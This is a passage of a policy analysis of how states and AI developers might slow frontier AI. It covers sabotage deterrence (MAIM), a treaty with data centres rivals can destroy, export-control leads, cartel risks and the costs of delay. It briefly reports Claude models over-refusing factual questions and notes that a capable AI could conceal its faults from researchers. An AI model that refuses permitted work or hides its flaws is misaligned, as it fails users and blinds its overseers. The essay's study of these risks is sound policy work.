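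MAGIC would ban advanced AI development outside its joint laboratory, enforced through whatever inspections its members can agree on. If the United States and China could enforce such a ban on each other and on everyone else, they would already have stopped most of the race without the laboratory. The laboratory would still make the ban easier to accept, because members would only be postponing the benefits of advanced AI until they could build it together. It might also make the ban last longer, since a government with no lawful way to pursue those benefits has more reason to seek them in secret.

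## Could threats or a commanding lead take the place of agreement?

A joint laboratory or an enforced ban requires rivals to agree on terms. Two other plans require less agreement. In the first, each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to dominance. In the second, a state or a group of allies builds a large enough lead that it can slow down alone without being overtaken.

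### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

Their argument depends on four claims. The first is that states will notice a rival's bid for dominance, because the bid needs enormous data centres. The second is that they can disable the project. The third is that they will prefer disabling it to letting it go ahead, since a rival in control of superintelligence could dominate them and a rival that lost control of it could destroy them. The fourth is that every state can foresee this, so none will make the bid.

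A state could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this ladder of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.

Milder attacks matter most, because a state will use them sooner. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 10 points, a rival's dominance at 0 and a war at −30, and suppose any attack on the rival's project succeeds. If bombing has a 10 percent chance of starting a war, it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30, or 6 points. That is better than waiting only if the rival's project has more than a 40 percent chance of bringing dominance. If secret sabotage has only a 1 percent chance of starting a war, it is worth 9.6 points, and the state will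 act once the rival's chance passes 4 percent. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the balance would become dangerously unstable.

### The nuclear comparison

The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, which works quite differently. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* credits that doctrine with preventing nuclear war between the superpowers for four decades.

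| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | To answer a nuclear attack | To disable a project before it succeeds |
| What a state must keep | Weapons that survive a first strike | A way to reach the rival's project |
| What must stay vulnerable | Both populations | Both countries' AI projects |
| The aim | No nuclear war | A delay of some years, until states find something more stable |

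Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that MAIM would restrain states as nuclear deterrence has. He and Oscar Delaney object that retaliation would be unreliable and that a victim might not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if no one can identify the saboteur. They see American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel to MAIM than nuclear deterrence.

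That parallel is not encouraging, because attacks on Iraq's and Iran's nuclear programmes delayed them without persuading either government to give up. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger, secret programme that used a different method. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on to install many more. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and was at war with Iran the following year. Unlike Iraq and Iran, China also has nuclear weapons that it could use to retaliate.

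### Would a rival notice in time?

Jason Ross Arnold objects that states can't see rival AI projects well and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND fear that poor intelligence could instead lead a state to attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that both dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. They add that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and that protecting them would take time that a developer needs to compete.

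This answers only part of the objection. A state can watch a data centre from space without learning that researchers inside have found a much better algorithm. And a declared threat of sabotage gives developers a new reason to hide and disperse their work, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme after Israel's 1981 airstrike.

Speed is a further difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis argues that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold if necessary. But with an earlier threshold, states would have less evidence of danger and would have to attack more projects that are harmless.

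Wildeford and Delaney raise the opposite doubt, that neither country could gain a decisive lead because their capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. MAIM therefore depends on a recursion being fast enough to leave rivals behind but slow enough for them to notice and respond. Nobody knows whether a real one would fall within that range.

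### Where the line is, and what crossing it costs

Critics also say that MAIM lacks a clear threshold for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion is a clear enough threshold, and that deterrence can work with some ambiguity. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

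An attack on a power grid, though, is a single event that everyone can recognise, whereas developers automate research little by little. At one company, AI systems might write all the code and run the experiments while people choose which experiments to run. At another, people might approve the AI's choices without reading them. A rival's spies would struggle to tell these companies apart, and the second company might sincerely deny that it had automated its research.

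Even a clear threat might not deter a state from seeking dominance. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. Suppose the present balance is worth 10 points to the state, dominance is worth 20, and a bid for dominance has a 10 percent chance of escaping sabotage. If failure merely returns the state to the present balance, bidding is worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10, or 11 points. The threat deters the bid only if the state would lose more than about 1.1 points, on top of the project itself, when the bid fails.

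Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow it down even if nobody attacked. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. They don't believe a state would go ahead if it expected all this. They argue that the threat of sabotage could at least steer such a state away from the riskiest methods.

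Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics who warn of war confuse self-defence with aggression, because the bid for dominance threatens other states' survival. They argue that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing from them, so limited sabotage could be the less dangerous alternative. That is plausible if both sides already see superintelligence as a threat to their existence. If only one does, the other will see sabotage as an unprovoked attack on its leading companies. Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage to become more accepted as governments grasp the danger, but acceptance would also make it easier to justify attacking a project that poses no danger.

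### A treaty with hostages

*AI 2040: Plan A* combines an agreement with a threat that Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls a version of MAIM. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a similar combination in 2023, an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

In the scenario, the United States and China each move their AI chips into data centres that the other can inspect, and they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. China might accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. The planners estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing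 chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips, far fewer than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for.

The two countries keep building chips during the slowdown, which makes a breakdown of the deal more dangerous every year. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that ten times the compute would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. Runaway progress that would have taken a year before the deal would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

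Plan A therefore makes the new chips easy to destroy. The United States might build its data centres in Mongolia, where China could reach them, and China might build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them coded permission. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the other's new compute, and both would return roughly to where they started. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says he hopes that placing data centres in other countries would allow this to happen without bloodshed.

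Forethought, a research organisation that broadly supports the plan, doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Suppose the United States breaks the deal in 2040, when in the scenario it has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Both countries also keep their pre-deal chips in storage, and the United States has 80 percent of those chips while China has 8 percent. If China destroys the American data centres and loses its own in return, only the stored chips are left, and China goes from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to stop the United States from rebuilding, and would lose its own factories and robots too.

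China would still gain by carrying out the threat if it feared the faster race enough. Suppose each country's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' compute, and China values its own safe win at 1, an American one at 0.3 and a disaster at 0. If the fast race has a 90 percent chance of disaster and the slower one 50 percent, racing is worth about 0.06 to China and destroying the data centres about 0.18. If the risks are instead 50 and 40 percent, racing is worth 0.28 and destroying the data centres 0.22. The threat's credibility therefore depends on how much China fears the faster race, and that fear would have to last through several changes of government.

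Forethought suggests freezing chip production and letting capability rise slowly through better software. If this arrangement broke down, the race that followed would be slower. But improved software is easier to steal than a data centre, and it may produce systems whose reasoning is harder to read.

A false alarm could be as dangerous as a violation. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that a country that fears for its exposed data centres has a reason to strike first, whereas a country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can wait. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan describes monitoring and punishment in detail but gives no procedure for making decisions. Two governments that disagreed about whether to raise the ceiling would have no rule for settling the dispute and could resort to very destructive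 force.

The planners give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent, and he considers every alternative worse.

### Getting ahead in order to slow down

Amodei has argued for a commanding lead since 2024. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, advance quickly, and deny adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he argued that export controls would hold autocracies back for a few years, giving democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully, with common laws to restrain their own companies. His September plan ends with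 an agreement between democracies and authoritarian states, so he sees the lead as preparation for a deal as well as a substitute for one.

Others want a lead because they think an agreement would constrain only the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American law would force American companies to comply. It compares this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the comparison, but the Soviet Union did destroy the missiles covered by the 1987 missile treaty, which placed inspectors at factory gates.

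The United States has used export policy to pursue a lead in AI for years. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes a framework, issued in January 2025, that capped exports of computing power to many countries and required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. One aim was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that May, but it has kept controls on China and extended them to rented chips. None of these rules requires anyone to use the resulting lead to improve safety.

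### How much lead is there to spend?

A leader can safely slow down only by as much as it is ahead, so it has to know the size of its lead. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If the United States paused for seven months when the real gap was four, China could pass it. A cautious government would therefore assume its lead was only four months.

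Comparisons of this kind mostly use released models, so they can miss part of a lead. When Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, the American lead was larger than the public could see. But a Chinese developer could also be holding back a model. The American lead in chips is much larger, at about ten to one in the pre-deal figures of the Plan A scenario. If those figures are roughly right, that advantage in compute has produced a lead of only months in capability.

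A lead of four months, or even seven, may be too short. Aschenbrenner imagined a six-month pause at a critical moment. Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AI, because a capable system could conceal its faults and researchers might have to restart training several times. If he is right, no lead that Epoch AI has measured would give developers enough time.

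The lead is also a national one, but each company decides how fast it works. An American developer that stopped alone for seven months would fall behind a domestic rival long before a Chinese company passed it. The United States can use its lead to slow down only if it restrains all its developers at once, through a law or an agreement that competition law permits. The plan therefore requires cooperation within the United States, even if it doesn't require any with China.

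### Theft, copying and the will to stop

A thief who copies a model's weights removes the whole lead at once. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax" against well-resourced states. Better security would protect the lead but conflict with MAIM, which depends on projects staying exposed to sabotage. Governments could partly reconcile the two by guarding the weights while leaving power lines and cooling equipment vulnerable. However, a spy who can corrupt a training run can probably also steal its results.

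Slowing down can be less risky for a leader whose rivals rely on copying it. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. If the leader stopped for a year, a developer that was seven months behind and could only imitate would catch up after seven months and then have nothing left to copy. A rival that could innovate would keep advancing. For this reason, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match it.

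The leader also has to want to stop. In the 2013 model it does, because a larger lead lets it take more precautions without losing. The record is less reassuring. Developers near the front delayed work by weeks or months in 2026, but the US government has not promised any delay. Bessent's claim that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is a reason to extend the lead rather than slow down. A government could make a promise to stop more believable by passing a law that halts training whenever a model fails certain safety tests, for as long as the lead exceeds a stated size.

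### When pressure supports a deal and when it spoils one

Sabotage can make up for slow inspections by making cheating on an agreement worse than keeping it. In the earlier example based on Aarne and Petrie's model, slow detection made defection worth 1.44 points, against 1 for keeping the agreement. If the other side could sabotage half of such attempts, defection would be worth only 0.72. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the ability to sabotage to lead to inspections in the first place, because rivals would prefer monitoring each other to a race in which each feared an attack.

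A threat of sabotage works best when it applies only to violations that both sides have defined. If a state reserves the right to sabotage any progress it finds worrying, its rival has no reason to behave well, because doing so wouldn't keep it safe.

Export controls involve a similar trade-off. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a laggard with an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If controls raise the lead to 0.3 without changing enmity, safety rises to 0.6. If they also make the laggard so resentful that enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3, below the original 0.4. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises American policymakers for treating the contest as zero-sum, which amounts to an enmity of 1.

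Controls do less damage if a rival can get them eased by making concessions. The United States could offer China more chips in return for inspections of the data centres that house them, giving up part of its lead to get an agreement. The November rule on rented chips reportedly came with no such offer, so China could not have avoided it by accepting inspectors.

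## What would cooperation cost, and who would lose by it?

A government that trades part of its lead for inspections bears that loss itself. People and companies that never signed the agreement also lose, because customers wait longer for better products, patients wait longer for treatments, and the rules keep some companies out of the market. Critics add that cooperation could make AI more dangerous by concentrating control of it and removing the pressure that rivals put on each other.

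### How a slowdown can enrich the companies that agree to it

Suppose two developers each earn $30 billion a year and spend $10 billion of it on training a new model, mainly because each fears losing customers to the other. If both agree to skip a year, they keep their customers and save $10 billion each, while the customers pay the same price for an older model. The developers would profit from this agreement even if the new models were harmless.

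Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz for the warning that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Their sources are Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026) and a July podcast, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). In the podcast, Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI companies, discussed what would happen if a handful of laboratories dominated AI. He was talking about restrictions on open models, before Amodei's essay appeared. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

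The charge could be true even if everyone involved is sincere. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Horowitz's business partner, Marc Andreessen, compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and which made bootleggers rich. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes that safety concerns motivate the call for pacing, but argues that a slowdown would also solve commercial problems that rapid progress has created for the leading developers.

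David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replies that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and competition, Clubic reports. That is plausible if a disaster would destroy the market or lead governments to close it. But the danger must also be real and the agreement must reduce it, and customers can't infer either from the developers' willingness to sign. They could learn more from how the developers use the savings, because an agreement that required the two to spend their $10 billion on safety research would no longer save them money.

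Safety rules can also favour large companies, even without an agreement to slow down. If outside audits cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue pays less than 0.2 percent of its revenue, while a start-up with $100 million pays half. A rule that applied only at the frontier would not affect the start-up until it reached the frontier. A limit on capability would even help it catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but an expensive licence would keep it out.

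Companies may also try to write the rules themselves. In autumn 2026, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, describes it as similar to but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another proposal. This is evidence of influence, though not quite the kind Sacks alleges, because a company that wanted to shut out newcomers would have more reason to ask for strict rules than weak ones.

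### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen's essay argues that AI could improve almost everything people use intelligence for, including medicine and science, and calls its development a moral obligation. In a manifesto later that year, he wrote that any slowdown would cost lives. If AI would save lives, he is right that a delay has victims. Let *B* be the benefit lost in each year of delay and *T* the length of the delay in years. Let *r* be the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of a disaster, and *L* the loss if the disaster happens. The delay is worth its cost if

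*r* × *L* > *B* × *T*.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. The table shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce the probability of a disaster to save as many lives as would be lost by waiting.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives a one-year delay costs | Reduction needed if the disaster kills everyone | Reduction needed if it kills 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
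| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.007 percentage points | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points | 6 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.7 points | 60 points |

Delaying AI by a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of human extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points, even if AI would end all death. If the disaster is more like a world war, the same delay could easily do more harm than good. The formula also works with money. If a year's delay costs $2 trillion and the disaster would cost $20 trillion, the delay has to make the disaster at least 10 percentage points less likely.

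Thompson objects to giving people who may one day exist the same moral weight as people alive today, because that makes almost any precaution seem justified. The table counts only people alive now, so the case for a short delay doesn't depend on that view.

It does depend on *r*, which nobody can measure. Andreessen considers it a category error to think that AI would decide to kill humanity, so for him the delay removes none of that risk. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reports that the economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias answers that the worriers expect AI to become enormously capable, with some chance that it then kills everyone. They have therefore advised buying shares in companies such as Nvidia, and that advice has paid off well. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity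 would die out, so share prices are a poor guide to the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh list Cowen's *A Doomsday Scenario for American AI* (2026) as a version of the argument that a rival will press ahead if one developer slows down. If the rival is just as careless, the delay removes no risk. But it also does the world little harm, because the rival's AI will cure diseases about as soon as the delayed one would have. Most of the loss falls on the developer that paused. A joint slowdown can remove more risk than a lone one, but it also postpones more of the benefits.

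Those benefits may arrive more slowly than Andreessen expects. *AI anxiety*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, points out that fewer than one in five American business establishments use AI, and that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. It also cites the economist Charles Jones, who argues that the slowest step in a process limits its overall output. For example, if AI proposes 1,000 promising drugs a year but hospitals can test only 100, a year without a better model may not reduce the number of new treatments.

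A slowdown at the frontier would also leave people free to use the models they already have. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the investment company Invesco expects these models to keep raising productivity as they get cheaper. Yglesias adds that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. These replies are good for a delay of a year or two but weaker for a delay of ten, which would also postpone whatever later systems could do to ease the bottlenecks.

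Rao (2026) suggests in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that slower development could bring progress sooner because it would go more smoothly. Boeing, for example, rushed out its 737 MAX to compete with Airbus, and American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. A few more months of testing might have cost the company much less. David Sacks has mocked Anthropic's Dario Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

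### One project in place of many

If every country closed its own frontier projects in favour of a joint laboratory, the people running it would have no rival to restrain them. A treaty banning the technology for everyone would reduce this danger, because nobody would have the system to abuse. However, the treaty's inspectors would need the authority to enter data centres and shut them down, and a government could use that authority against a university or company that had criticised it.

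This objection is stronger if several developers would otherwise stay roughly level, because a joint monopoly would then concentrate power that would have remained divided. But if a race would end with one state dominating the others, a joint laboratory in which several governments hold votes would divide power more than the race would.

A single project would also have fewer people looking for its mistakes. Suppose each project has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault in any system it checks. If three projects check the same system independently, the chance that all three miss the fault is 0.1 percent. But if each builds a faulty system and checks only its own, the chance that at least one fault gets through is about 27 percent. Extra checkers reduce the danger, but extra builders increase it if any one of them can cause a shared disaster. A joint laboratory could build one system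 and pay several outside teams to attack it, although teams working for the same employer may miss the same faults it does.

Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard for slowing recursive self-improvement without concentrating power. The developer with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. A developer in second place could then use the best model to build a better one, take the lead and become subject to the same rule. The frontier might therefore keep advancing, although Howard thinks it would stand still by definition. The proposal would limit how long anyone stayed ahead more than it would limit the pace of progress. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself. He was criticising Anthropic, which he said used its best model for frontier research while trying to stop others from doing so.

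### What rivals do for safety

Critics also doubt that developers need an agreement to be careful. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to Amodei's call by saying that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product, Clubic reports. According to AP, the consumers suing four developers over the alleged slowdown object to what their complaint calls substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself for safety.

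Customers can hold a developer accountable if its model deletes their files, but a developer can't pay for a catastrophe that does more damage than the company is worth, even if the victims can sue. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $50 trillion of damage, its shareholders bear at most 2 percent of the harm.

Rivals may find faults that customers miss. Google's Project Zero team looks for security flaws in other companies' software as well as its own, and usually publishes them if the maker hasn't fixed them within 90 days. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. The companies had to cooperate, because each switched off some safeguards so that the other could test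 properly. But each also had an interest in finding the other's faults, which would disappear if they merged but not if they slowed down together as separate companies.

Separate companies can also try different approaches to safety. If three approaches to alignment each have an independent 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one will work is 66 percent, compared with 30 percent for a laboratory that pursues only one. In *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Clément Delangue considers competition rather than consolidation essential to the industry's future. But competition doesn't guarantee variety, since developers in a hurry often copy whatever works for the leader. A joint laboratory with enough time and money could pursue all three approaches.

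### Who has no say

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could lose more from an agreement than other companies. Once they publish a model's weights, they cannot withdraw the model or add safeguards to it, as a company that runs a model on its own servers can. They also cannot monitor how people use it, so a rule that required monitoring would amount to a ban on publishing powerful models. The best argument for restricting open-weight models is that nobody can recall a dangerous one once thousands of people have copied it.

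These developers do have powerful supporters. In July 2026, 35 companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and Horowitz's firm, signed an open letter to Washington in support of open-source AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, publicised the letter. Nvidia can sell more chips if more companies run their own models. Start-ups that depend on free models also benefit from open-source AI, but they have much less influence.

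China objects that American companies and their allies would write the rules first. China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. Alberto quotes another state-run paper, the Global Times, describing the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude China from governing the technology. The plan does include authoritarian states, but only in its third step.

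The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how such an order of events can cause lasting resentment. It recognises only states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. India called this discriminatory, refused to sign, and exploded its first nuclear device in 1974.

Most countries would have no say in a bargain between the United States and China. Countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh would benefit if it prevented a disaster, without giving up any frontier projects of their own. But they could also lose if it delayed cheap medical advice from AI in places with few doctors. According to Tech Policy Press, China is trying to spread its technology abroad through open models, while the United States relies on control to keep its lead. Governments that fear losing access may therefore prefer the Chinese approach, even if it makes a limit on AI harder to enforce.

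The public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster or a long delay, but *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026) argues that they are absent from the negotiations. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. An agreement on frontier AI could leave those problems untouched, because companies could stop training better models and still build data centres to sell the ones they had. But governments can regulate both frontier training and data centres, and fear of a future disaster doesn't make existing problems, such as noise from data centres, harder to address.

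### Safeguards and the objections they meet

Public oversight answers part of the cartel objection. If developers had to publish their agreement and get a regulator's approval, outsiders could see whether it covered prices or customers as well as safety. The lead lawyer in the consumers' suit, Nick Rowley, objects specifically to letting "private self-serving agreements" control AI safety. But oversight does not reduce the losses from delay, and it protects the public only if the regulator has enough experts of its own to question what the companies tell it.

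Open membership would let any developer or state join on the same terms as the founders, which would answer the objections of newcomers and of countries outside the original agreement. It suits an agreement to limit capabilities better than a joint laboratory, where each new member could steal the laboratory's work. A larger group is also harder to keep together.

An expiry date limits the harm from delay and stops temporary rules from becoming permanent protection for the companies that wrote them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But if members know when an agreement will end, they have less reason to comply near the end, and expecting this can lead them to break it earlier. Regular reviews at which members can renew the agreement avoid this problem and still let them drop rules that have proved useless.

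The parties could also limit an agreement to stated risks. They might restrict only models that can break into computer systems unaided or help someone make a biological weapon, and leave alone those that translate documents or read X-rays. This would reduce the harm from delay and give companies less opportunity to disguise a cartel as a safety rule. It works less well for general systems, because a model that can design a vaccine may also provide much of the information needed to make a weapon.

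These safeguards offer little protection against a joint laboratory with a monopoly on the most powerful AI. The people who controlled it could ignore an expiry date or a regulator's order unless someone outside had the means to stop them.
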